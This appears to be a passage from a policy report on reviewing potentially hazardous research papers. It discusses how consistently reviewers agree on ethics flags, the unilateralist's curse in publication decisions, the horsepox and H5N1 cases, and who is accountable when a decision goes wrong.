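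Agreement between reviewers is only indirect evidence that they are accurate. Two evaluators may agree simply because they share a prejudice, according to *Unjournal data update* from The Unjournal, a group that publishes evaluations of research. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if a question has a right answer and two reviewers give opposite answers, one of them is wrong.

### Which papers to flag

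NeurIPS 2021 chose a tenth of its papers at random and had two committees review each one independently. The organisers wanted to know how much luck affects acceptance, but the experiment also showed how consistently reviewers use the ethics flag. Bengio and colleagues report the flags for the 882 papers that both committees reviewed but don't give an agreement statistic, so the calculations below are not theirs.

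| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have had about 0.6 papers in common on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882). An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the committees were probably responding to something in the papers. But their agreement was weak. The second committee flagged 13 per cent of the papers the first had flagged, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

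The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent expected by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11. This figure is imprecise, since kappa would have been 0.07 if the overlap had been two papers and 0.16 if it had been four.

Decisions about acceptance were more consistent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of the papers. If each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, kappa for acceptance was roughly 0.4. They also report that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. By comparison, the second committee did not flag 20 of the 23 papers (87 per cent) that the first had flagged.

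Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. Across the whole main track, 97 per cent of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer, and eight had more. If each paper had four reviewers, random flagging would have produced about three papers with more than one flag, so agreement was only slightly better than chance. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because reviewers have little reason to flag a paper that they can see a colleague has already flagged.

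### Papers already flagged

Two ethics reviewers read 202 of the flagged papers. At least one reviewer ticked "no ethical issue" for 61 per cent of these, and the other reviewer disagreed in 42 per cent of those. The reviewers were therefore split on about 26 per cent of the 202 papers. Both ticked "no ethical issue" for about 35 per cent, and neither did for the remaining 39 per cent.

If an unticked box means that the reviewer saw an issue, the pairs agreed on about 74 per cent of the papers. Reviewers ticked the box about half the time, so they would have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.49, much higher than for the original flags.

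Reviewers agreed less about whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82 per cent of the papers, at least one reviewer said they had not, and in 43 per cent of those cases the other said they had. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.23. Some of the measured disagreement may come from a confusing form, because these answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Both reviewers saw no issue in 35 per cent of the papers, so in at least 17 per cent of all the papers, neither reviewer saw an issue but at least one said the authors had failed to acknowledge it.

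### Why the flags agree so much less

Ethics reviewers had an easier task than technical reviewers. They knew that someone was worried about the paper and often knew what kind of problem to look for. The organisers had also matched them to papers by expertise. Technical reviewers had to notice the problem while checking the science, then decide whether it warranted expert review. Ethics reviewers could also join the discussion of the paper, so some may have seen their colleague's opinion before finalising their own.

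Kappa also tends to be low when problems are rare, even if the reviewers are good. In the imaginary conference described earlier, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the hazardous papers and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless ones. If two panels with those abilities read the same papers and made their mistakes independently, kappa would be 0.63 with half the papers hazardous, 0.22 with 1 per cent hazardous, and 0.03 with only 10 of the 10,000 submissions hazardous, as in the original example. The panels are equally skilled in all three cases. Kappa falls because, when hazards are rare, most flags are false alarms, and the two panels' false alarms seldom fall on the same paper.

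A low kappa could therefore mean that the NeurIPS committees missed many problems, raised many false alarms, or both. Two very different possibilities fit the 2021 counts:

- **Mostly false alarms:** only about four of the 882 papers had a real problem. Each committee caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the other papers.
- **Mostly misses:** every flag was correct. The second committee found three of the 23 problem papers that the first had found, or about 13 per cent. If its 22 flags were 13 per cent of all the problem papers, there were about 169, and each committee missed most of them.

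The truth is probably in between. Both ethics reviewers saw an issue in 39 per cent of the flagged papers, and at least one did in 65 per cent. If 39 to 65 per cent of the flags in the experiment were correct, a similar calculation suggests that roughly 30 to 70 of the 882 papers had problems. Each committee would have caught between a fifth and a third of them.

This estimate is very rough because it depends on an overlap of only three papers. It also assumes that all problems are equally easy to notice. If the committees mostly agreed on a few obvious cases, they missed an even larger share of the rest. But the estimate is still useful because conferences have published so little about misses.

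None of this measures agreement about misuse specifically. Just under 20 per cent of the papers flagged in 2021 raised misuse-type concerns. At that rate, each committee in the experiment probably flagged only four or five such papers, and the expected number among the three shared papers is below one. Reviewers might agree more about a working method for attacking a computer system than about inadequate documentation of a dataset. They might also agree less, because misuse depends on what other people do later.

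### Eighteen dual-use reviewers

More direct evidence comes from biology. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced dual-use reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. For each project, participants read a summary of four to eight pages, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and then rated the overall dual-use risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Participants could choose how many projects to assess, and 8 to 11 experts rated each project.

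Expert ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale, so an institution that consulted one expert about either project could have got a very different answer from another. The average ratings of three projects were too close for the researchers to distinguish statistically.

Participants also considered eight precautions, ranging from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60 per cent of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 58 per cent, given that experts endorsed an average of 2.43 precautions per project. Experts agreed most often about modifying or stopping a project (81 per cent), mainly because few of them wanted to do either.

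The precaution closest to hazard review was "manage communications", which meant taking special care in how a team communicated its work. Experts and students together endorsed it in 58 of 100 assessments, so they were fairly evenly divided.

Greene and colleagues expected experts to agree with each other more than students did, because experts might share a body of knowledge. They found no evidence of this, though with only 18 experts the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Experts did rate the projects as less risky on average (2.32, compared with 2.93 for students). The gap was widest for a project involving psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, which experts rated 1.80 and students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use, which a sentence in the instructions could clarify.

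The researchers also gave participants the official definition of DURC and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research could meet it. Experts' answers ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. Experts at opposite ends of that range are unlikely to flag the same papers.

### Would a panel do better?

US policy required institutions to review DURC with panels of at least five people, so a single expert's view would not normally decide the outcome. Groups can pool what their members know about the science and possible attackers, and Greene and colleagues expect group ratings to vary less than individual ones.

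A small panel can miss a fairly common opinion by chance. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on insect vectors wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts held that view, a random panel of five would include nobody who held it about 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵). One of eight experts wanted to stop the psilocybin project, and the same calculation gives 51 per cent. These estimates are imprecise, since one expert changing sides would shift them a lot, but they suggest that two institutions could reach different decisions on the same project because of who happened to be on each panel.

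Discussion may not correct this. People who already agree tend to become more confident when they talk to each other, so a panel with no early dissenter is unlikely to gain one later. A panel may also stay divided after long discussion, as the NSABB did when it voted 12 to 6 on one of the H5N1 papers.

The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree in practice. Its participants worked alone and could not question the project teams, and several complained that they lacked information. The researchers also chose projects that had raised concerns before, and iGEM's rules exclude the most obviously dangerous work, so the cases were mostly borderline. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) discusses a similar problem in grant review, where one study of top-quality proposals had reported no agreement beyond chance. When all the proposals are similarly good,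 small differences of opinion can outweigh the differences between them. The participants would almost certainly have agreed more if they had also reviewed some plainly harmless projects and some plainly dangerous ones.

The participants were also judging projects rather than finished papers. Greene and colleagues suspect that experts gave lower ratings partly because they expected more of the projects to fail. A journal editor can see whether an experiment worked, which removes one source of disagreement, but still has to guess who might use the results.

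### Funding panels at Stanford and in the EU

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines AI research proposals before the university releases funding. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe its first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. At least two panellists read each proposal, usually one from its broad field and one from a different discipline. Each panellist privately scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel then met to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern.

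The panellists disagreed about how aggressively to point out problems or recommend rejection. They also debated when a flaw in a study's method becomes an ethical problem. Sociologists may think it does if false conclusions could influence public policy. Two panellists could therefore see the same risk in a proposal and still score it differently.

In one case, the researchers and the panellists both understood the danger but disagreed about how much the research would add to it. The researchers proposed building AI models that analyse satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. They acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that these governments could already collect the data they needed. The panellists replied that this argument assumed a malicious user would find other datasets and models more attractive.

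The panel dealt with such disagreements by asking for changes. It sent all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones back to the researchers for a response, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues say the projects still carried risks, but the researchers had suitable plans for reducing them. A conference has much less time to negotiate like this, and its authors have already finished the research.

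Researchers and reviewers can disagree too. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the ethics issues that applicants for EU research grants listed in their proposals with those that outside experts found. Across 4,936 proposals, applicants listed about 8,000 issues and experts about 18,300. The study included only proposals that experts had approved with conditions, and left out those where the experts had nothing to add, so the gap across all proposals must be smaller. Most of the issues concerned human participants, personal data and similar matters, although the EU's checklist also covers dual use and misuse.

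### How consistently people score software flaws

Computer security has a much more detailed rating system than hazard review, but its users still disagree. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns the answers to eight questions about a software flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. Many companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four flaws each.

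One of the eight questions asks whether an attack on the flawed component can affect other parts of the system. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers analysed this question, about 60 per cent of participants said no and 40 per cent yes, even though the flaws were quite different. Agreement, measured by Finn's coefficient, never exceeded 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Participants agreed more on where an attacker has to be, for example on the same local network or anywhere on the internet, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.75. The highest value partly reflects how the statistic treats neighbouring categories, since nearly 30 per cent of participants still disagreed with the majority.

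Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. They put the flaw in a different severity band in 51 of 118 cases (43 per cent), and 68 per cent of these participants changed at least one rating. Some of the changes may have been small, because a score that rises from 6.9 to 7.0 moves from "medium" to "high". Still, if people often disagree with their own earlier ratings, part of the disagreement between two reviewers probably comes from each reviewer's own inconsistency, which more expertise or discussion may not remove.

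Wunder and colleagues also examined whose answers matched the official guidance. Years of experience made no measurable difference. Neither did the official training course, but so few participants had taken it that this is weak evidence. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who knew how it handled tricky cases. This may mean the documentation helps, or that careful people are more likely to read it. About 30 per cent of participants had never read it.

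The study focused on questions that experts had called difficult, so it overstates disagreement across CVSS as a whole. It also tested version 3.1. The same German university, FAU, began testing version 4 with its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024). Even so, scoring a known flaw should be easier than judging a paper's potential for misuse. CVSS raters have official definitions and worked examples. Hazard reviewers usually have much less guidance, and they also have to predict how likely an attack is, which CVSS raters don't.

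### Attempts to improve agreement

Conference organisers have tried several ways to make flags more consistent, but they do not appear to have tested whether any worked. Bengio and colleagues recommended more guidance and training for reviewers. A year later, Luccioni and colleagues passed on suggestions for a compulsory comment box, worked examples of when to use the flag, and regular "office hours" when reviewers could ask questions. A compulsory box may not help much, since many ACL reviewers ignored a similar requirement.

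NAACL had already tried training for its 2021 conference, when the chairs of its ethics committee wrote what *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) calls "excellent new FAQs and training materials". Reviewers and area chairs then flagged about 150 papers. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), NAACL's programme chairs call ethics review highly valuable but "very difficult to execute well", and argue that as much of it as possible should happen before authors submit their papers. The number of flags doesn't show whether the training helped, because nobody knows how much untrained reviewers would have agreed about the same papers.

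Triage by ethics chairs can make decisions more consistent within a conference, since a few people apply their own standard to every flagged paper. But different chairs might have picked other papers from the 391 flagged at ACL 2024, and the next year's chairs may well have been stricter or more lenient. Triage also misses any hazardous paper that no one flagged.

Greene and colleagues tested one aid, the questions from the government guidance. Their students rated each project after reading about it and again after answering the questions. The average rating barely changed, which suggests that the questions did not make students more or less worried overall. But the average doesn't show whether the questions improved agreement, because cautious students could have lowered their ratings while relaxed ones raised theirs.

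A conference could test whether worked examples improve agreement in a fairly small experiment. Its organisers could select 200 old submissions, about half of them flagged, and give them to four panels, two of which would also get the examples. They could then check whether the two panels with examples agreed with each other more than the two without. Including so many flagged papers would avoid the problem of low prevalence. If those papers had been flagged for possible misuse, the experiment would also measure agreement on hazards directly.

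Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members form a private opinion and share it before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the others. They also recommend that reviewers explain what harm they expect and how it would happen. For the paper on making chatbots ignore their safety training, one reviewer might worry about criminals copying the prompts and another about the general method. Both might rate the risk as 4 out of 5, but cutting the prompts would address only the first reviewer's concern.

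Better explanations won't settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, so Greene and colleagues suggest making precautions less burdensome. People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on an easy way to reduce it. The chatbot paper's reviewers may never agree on how dangerous it is, but they could probably all support warning the affected companies before publication.

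## Can one venue's refusal keep a result from spreading?

One venue's refusal usually can't keep a result from spreading, because authors can post a preprint before a conference or journal decides, and they can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. A refusal keeps a result private only if the authors accept it or every other venue they try also refuses.

### Preprints before the decision

Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors can post a preprint with their names on it before or during review without risking rejection, although "aggressive advertising" of the paper may break the rules. The *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for papers and 24 September for decisions. A paper posted on deadline day would have been public for two months when most ethics reviewers started work, and for 141 days when the decision was due.

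The best figures on how many authors post their papers before a conference's decision come from ICLR. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that 1,083 ICLR submissions, or 19.59 per cent, were on arXiv before the decision, many of them posted after submission. ICLR accepted 49.39 per cent of these papers, a significantly higher rate than for the others, so more than 19.59 per cent of accepted papers were already public. These figures are old, and NeurIPS does not appear to have published its own.

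If hazardous papers are posted early as often as other papers, about one in five is online before the conference decides. Ethics reviewers can still improve the official version, for example by having the authors cut working prompts, but they cannot prevent disclosure.

The other four papers can still appear online after a rejection. NeurIPS gives authors two weeks to choose to make a rejected paper public on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and the rule makes no exception for papers rejected on ethical grounds. The conference's code of ethics does prohibit circulating research that facilitates illegal activity. But NeurIPS can only punish the authors, and has no power over a paper on someone else's website.

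Some reviewers find preprints of the submissions. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021, and more than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Finding a preprint undermines anonymity, but the reviewer then knows that the information is already public. Outside the review process, the researchers estimated the visibility of preprints at about 11 per cent for authors from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7 per cent for the rest. Most people in the field evidently don't come across a given preprint, but that is little protection against a malicious reader who searches for the subject.

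### The unilateralist's curse

Even without preprints, a paper refused by one venue may get into another. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several parties can each release something and each acts on its own judgement, it will be released if any one of them thinks it should be. Even if they all act for the common good and are as likely to overestimate the danger as to underestimate it, having more parties makes it more likely that at least one will be too optimistic.

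One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

Suppose the authors of a hazardous paper are willing to try five venues, and each venue has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting it. If the venues judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts is:

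1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 0.41, or 41 per cent

To bring this back down to 10 per cent, each venue would have to cut its error rate to about 2 per cent. These figures change if the venues share information or tend to make the same mistakes.

| How the five venues judge the paper | Chance that it comes out |
|---|---|
| Independently | 41% |
| Three always follow the same adviser, the other two judge independently | 27% |
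| The first explains any refusal to the others, which cuts their error rate to 3% | 20% |
| All five always reach the same verdict | 10% |
| All five vote independently and obey the majority | 0.9% |

If venues' judgements are correlated, a hazardous paper has fewer separate chances to get through, but a harmless paper is more likely to be refused everywhere. Suppose each of five venues wrongly refuses 10 per cent of harmless papers. If they judge independently, all five will refuse about one harmless paper in 100,000. If they always agree, all five will refuse one in ten.

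The error rate also depends on how harmful the paper is. Bostrom and colleagues model each party's estimate of the value of publishing as the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single party would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of five would do so about 58 per cent of the time. If it is −2, the figures are about 2 and 11 per cent. The curse is therefore strongest for mildly harmful papers. This is reassuring only if editors can recognise very harmful papers, and the mousepox case suggests that they can't always do so.

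Venues that can't communicate can still compensate by being stricter. An editor who thinks a paper is safe can ask whether it would still seem safe if every other editor had judged it dangerous. In one version of the model, the best policy with four parties is to publish only if the estimated value is at least 1, rather than whenever it is above zero.

An AI developer can also delay its own papers, as DeepMind does, but another laboratory may make the same discovery and publish it.

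Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggest that deference to authority once offset the curse by holding scientists back, but is much weaker today. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession.

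### The horsepox paper

A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and described the work in a paper. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Some wrote to journals urging them not to publish it, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*.

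ScienceAlert reports that two journals rejected the horsepox synthesis paper. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) says the rejections were at least partly due to biosecurity concerns. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018.

Its publisher, PLOS, had first asked a committee of editors and outside experts to review the risk of misuse. They unanimously supported publication. They thought the study used known methods, gave no new information that specifically enabled someone to make smallpox, and could lead to better vaccines. Thiel (2018), the paper's academic editor, made a similar argument in *Synthetic viruses* and pointed out that other scientists had already reported the individual steps.

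Noyce and Evans, two of the horsepox paper's authors, accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that the work was dual use research of concern (DURC). They argued that talented scientists didn't need their paper as a blueprint, and that anyone else would lack the training and facilities to use it. They had also asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper before publication.

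Pandora Report called the committee's defence "woefully insufficient". It objected that the researchers had solved several practical problems in applying known methods to this virus, and that the US already had a safer smallpox vaccine in its stockpile. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, also thought the benefits didn't justify the risks.

The two sides measured marginal hazard differently. The committee and Thiel asked whether the methods were new, while the critics asked what someone could do with the finished paper that they couldn't do without it. The critics' question is better, because a paper that combines known steps successfully can save readers a lot of trial and error. But that doesn't show how much this paper saved anyone, and Noyce and Evans may be right that few people could use it.

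Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, raised the possibility that this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The horsepox paper's route to publication fits, since two journals rejected it before PLOS, the most permissive of the three, published it. However, it is an example of the curse only if publication was a mistake, and experts still disagreed about that after a long public argument. PLOS already knew about the critics' concerns, so just telling it about the earlier rejections might not have changed the outcome.

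A third rejection might not have achieved much either. The experiment was in the news by July 2017, when *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* (Branswell, 2017) reported on it. By then the idea hazard was already public, and a journal could at most have withheld the details, which the researchers could have posted themselves.

### A shared hold on preprints

Smith and Sandbrink propose that if one preprint server flags a paper as potentially concerning, the others agree not to post it until it has gone through appropriate peer review. They think this is feasible because there are few prominent servers compared with journals. They name five that could take part: bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and preprints.org.

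Such an agreement would have applied to the paper that bioRxiv declined and arXiv later posted. But it works only if authors submit to the strict server first. If they submit first to arXiv, where a moderator may spend a minute on each paper, probably nobody will flag the paper and the hold will never begin. Authors could also post on a server outside the agreement or on their own website. Smith and Sandbrink therefore want funders, institutions and perhaps journals to encourage authors to use servers with proper screening.

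The hold would also end at peer review, when the decision passes to a journal. If that journal refuses, the authors can try another, as the horsepox team did. The proposal would reduce the curse among a few servers but not among thousands of journals.

### The cost of a single veto

Giving every server a veto creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block something, the most pessimistic party decides, and too many good things get blocked. They compare this to the permanent members' veto in the United Nations Security Council.

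To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose five preprint servers independently check the 10,000 papers from the imaginary conference described earlier. Like the conference's reviewers, each server catches 80 per cent of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| Rule for holding a paper | Hazardous papers held (of 10) | Harmless papers held (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| One server checks and flags it | 8 | 200 |
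| At least one of five flags it | almost 10 | 960 |
| At least two of five flag it | 9.9 | 38 |

Letting any one server veto a paper would catch two more hazardous papers than one server working alone, but would also raise about 760 more false alarms. Requiring two flags looks much better, but the calculation overstates its advantage because servers would probably overlook many of the same well-hidden hazards. Five servers would also have to read every paper.

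Under Smith and Sandbrink's proposal, a server would normally check only the papers it received, so the number of false alarms wouldn't have to rise. But each false alarm would do more harm. Researchers whose harmless paper is flagged by mistake can currently submit it to another server, but under a shared hold they might have to wait months for peer review. The proposal would be considerably fairer if they could appeal to a specialist within a few days.

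To enforce a hold, servers also have to tell each other which papers they flagged. If someone leaked this shared list, it would create an attention hazard and could embarrass researchers whose papers were harmless. Servers could reduce both risks by sharing only titles and authors' names, but the next screener would then have to guess what the danger was. Bostrom and colleagues note the same difficulty, since sometimes the dispute is about whether sharing the information is wise.

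### Oversight before the research starts

Smith and Sandbrink conclude that preprints weaken any system that relies on journals to catch hazards, and that oversight should therefore begin when researchers design and fund a project, before anyone has a result to leak.

They suggest building on preregistration, in which researchers file a study plan before they begin. The website that accepts the plan could ask about misuse and refer worried researchers to an expert. Some journals already go further and review a study's introduction and methods before the work starts, then guarantee to publish the results if the researchers follow the plan. During that review, an editor could send a risky plan to a biosecurity expert, who could recommend a safer design, suggest what to leave out of the eventual paper, or advise against doing the study.

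Reviewing a study's preregistered plan would give reviewers much more influence than they have over a finished manuscript. But preregistration suits studies that test a specific hypothesis, and Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that worrying biological research is more often exploratory. A public review of a dangerous plan could also reveal how to misuse the research.

Early oversight also has gaps between countries. The horsepox team worked in Canada with private money, outside the rules that the US National Institutes of Health attaches to its funding. Canada's own rules are broader and, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, require every institution that works with pathogens to assess dual-use risks, whoever funds the work. Noyce and Evans say they obtained all the institutional approvals they needed. Critics who think the experiment should never have happened therefore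 need stricter criteria as well as an earlier review.

### Coordination by 2026

As of October 2026, no group of preprint servers, journals or AI conferences appears to have announced an agreement to hold hazardous papers jointly. Staff at different venues may still discuss particular papers privately.

The closest equivalent in biology is the misuse guidelines that journal editors agreed on in 2003. Bostrom and colleagues think such an agreement may have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse, because journals that followed it would all look for misuse and seek outside advice. But each editor still decided separately, and a refusal at one journal didn't bind another. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help develop common criteria for redacting or delaying specific details.

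AI conferences have a limited way to warn each other. NeurIPS can tell "sister conferences" who has broken its code of ethics. This is a punishment for misconduct, so it wouldn't normally apply to authors who wrote a hazardous paper in good faith. It also identifies the authors rather than the hazard, so another conference that received the same paper might not know what to look for.

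## Who is responsible when a decision is wrong?

The people who decide whether to publish a hazardous paper rarely have to explain their decision to the people a mistake would harm. Someone can be "responsible" for a decision because they made it, have to justify it, or suffer if it turns out badly, and in hazard review these are usually different people.

Suppose a conference accepts a paper on making chatbots ignore their safety training, and criminals use its prompts to run a fraud. The programme committee made the decision, but the harm falls on the victims, who have probably never heard of the conference. If the committee wrongly rejects the paper, the authors lose a publication, companies may not learn how to protect their chatbots, and other researchers may spend months rediscovering the flaw.

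Authors know at once when a venue refuses their paper, and they can complain. People harmed because a venue accepted a hazardous paper seldom find out that a paper was involved. Organisers therefore hear much more about papers wrongly refused than about papers wrongly accepted, which may make them more willing to accept doubtful ones.

In *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, Resnik (2024) asks who faces the risks of dangerous research, who benefits, and whether the public has a say. In the US, the committees that oversee certain laboratory experiments must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. No comparable rule appears to require conferences or journals to include members of the public when deciding whether to publish.

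### Decisions, appeals and records

| Body | Who decides | How authors can object | Records | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Programme committee | They answer reviews before the decision | Flags stay private, but authors of accepted papers can publish their ethics reviews | NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status |
| ACL conferences | Programme chairs | They answer reviews before the decision | Ethics chairs compile totals | A committee hears complaints |
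| Preprint servers | Staff and volunteer screeners | arXiv hears authors' appeals | No totals for misuse | medRxiv very rarely removes a paper |
| Journals | Editor | Depends on the journal | Few totals | Some publishers can retract or remove a paper |
| AI developers | Managers | They argue with internal reviewers | Mostly private | Outsiders have examined a few safety reports |

Most of these objections can correct only a mistaken finding that a paper is hazardous. An author can ask arXiv to reconsider a refusal, but someone who thinks arXiv should have refused a paper it posted can't use that appeal.

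In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes no appeal after the final decision. When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research, finds that someone has broken its publication rules, either side can appeal in writing within 30 days (ACM, 2025). The appeal must include new material or other substantive information that might change the result, and the appeals committee's decision is final. A similar procedure would suit hazard decisions fairly well, since an author could show, for example, that a company had already repaired the flaw described in the paper.

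The three papers that ACL accepted in 2024 despite serious ethical issues show that it can be hard to say who is answerable. One ethics reviewer and one ethics chair had examined each paper. After reading the authors' responses and the senior area chairs' recommendations, the programme chairs accepted two papers for the main conference and one for Findings, a secondary publication. The ethics chairs then repeated their concerns to the authors. The ethics chairs' report doesn't describe the issues or give the senior area chairs' reasons, so readers can't tell whether the authors had solved the problems or the senior area chairs had thought them less serious.

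If one of these papers later helped someone do harm, the ethics chairs could point out that they had objected, the senior area chairs that they had only made recommendations, the programme chairs that they had followed those recommendations, and the authors that the conference had approved their paper. Each defence would be reasonable, but together they would leave the victims with no one to hold responsible.

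ACL has a way to deal with authors who break its rules. In 2024 its ethics chairs advised researchers to warn a company before publishing a flaw in its product. Since April 2025, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), has required authors who describe a new attack to try to contact the technology's developers at least 30 days before publishing it anywhere, including on a preprint server. The 30 days can overlap with peer review. Authors must record whom they contacted, how and when, and any replies.

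Suppose the chatbot team emails the affected companies on a Monday and posts a preprint that Friday. Anyone who notices can complain to ACL's Publication Ethics Committee. *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) describes the committee's procedure. If the committee's chairs think the complaint has merit, the authors get two weeks to respond. At least three members examine the evidence and reach a provisional decision within three weeks. The authors then have two weeks to rebut it. ACL's executive committee votes on any penalty. It can order changes to the paper, remove it, or ban its authors from ACL venues for one to five years. Either side can appeal to the executive committee, which may order a new investigation by different people.

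This is the most complete procedure any of these conferences has published, but it covers misconduct rather than mistakes. If the authors gave 30 days' notice and the programme chairs then badly underestimated the danger, nobody would have broken a rule. Its examples of reviewer misconduct include hiding a conflict of interest and demanding needless citations, but not misjudging a hazard. The committee also deletes its records after five years, although harm from research can appear much later.

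### Preprint servers, journals and companies

Preprint servers mainly warn readers not to rely too heavily on the papers they post. medRxiv, for example, tells readers that its preprints have not been peer reviewed and should not guide medical treatment. A warning about reliability does not stop someone from misusing an accurate paper.

Journals make it easier to identify who decided, because editors usually work under their own names. When *Science* published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, its editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the NSABB had objected, according to *Dual dual-use research of concern*. Readers who thought he was reckless knew whom to criticise and could read his reasons.

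Editors can also get advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which issues guidelines for journals and publishers. Science Editor reports that COPE representatives attended a meeting with journal editors and US officials on the review of dual-use papers. ACL drew on COPE's guidelines when writing its own policy. COPE expects its member journals to have a clear process for complaints and appeals, but under its guidance the editor still makes the decision.

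At an AI company, managers decide what gets published, and an author who disagrees may have nobody independent to appeal to. The law mostly doesn't cover these decisions. Under California's law on safety reports, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to publish a required document or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. This gives the company a reason to be honest in its safety reports, but it doesn't hold anyone responsible for an ordinary research paper that turns out to be dangerous, or for one that managers suppressed without good reason.

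### The Dutch export licence

In April 2012, the Dutch government made it a potential crime for a scientist to send a paper to a journal without permission. *Science* was ready to publish Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper after the NSABB withdrew its objections. EU export rules cover technology that could help someone make biological weapons, and they list highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. Because *Science* is an American journal, officials treated sending it the manuscript as an export.

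Enemark (2017) explains in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that no European government had required such a permit before. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Officials discussed the risks with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague, and Fouchier then applied under protest. The minister granted the permit on 27 April.

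His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain. A district court rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that the paper went beyond known methods and that *Science*'s willingness to publish it was a sign that the results were new. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court also regarded making the virus airborne as "a practical goal" and held that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research.

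In mid-2015 an appeal court set this ruling aside without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand a permit. Fouchier had received one, so he had suffered no damage and had no case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity and ethics, told Arms Control Law in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that most people thought scientists still had to ask for a permit. Anyone who disagreed could go to court before applying, but the paper might then have to wait for years.

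The Dutch authors had more ways to challenge the decision than conference authors do. They knew which minister had made it, and Erasmus could file an objection and then go to court. But the minister's explanation was brief. He said he had weighed the benefits and risks, and cited outside experts, the NSABB's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. Enemark finds it unclear exactly how the minister reached his conclusion, and neither court had to consider whether he had judged the danger correctly.

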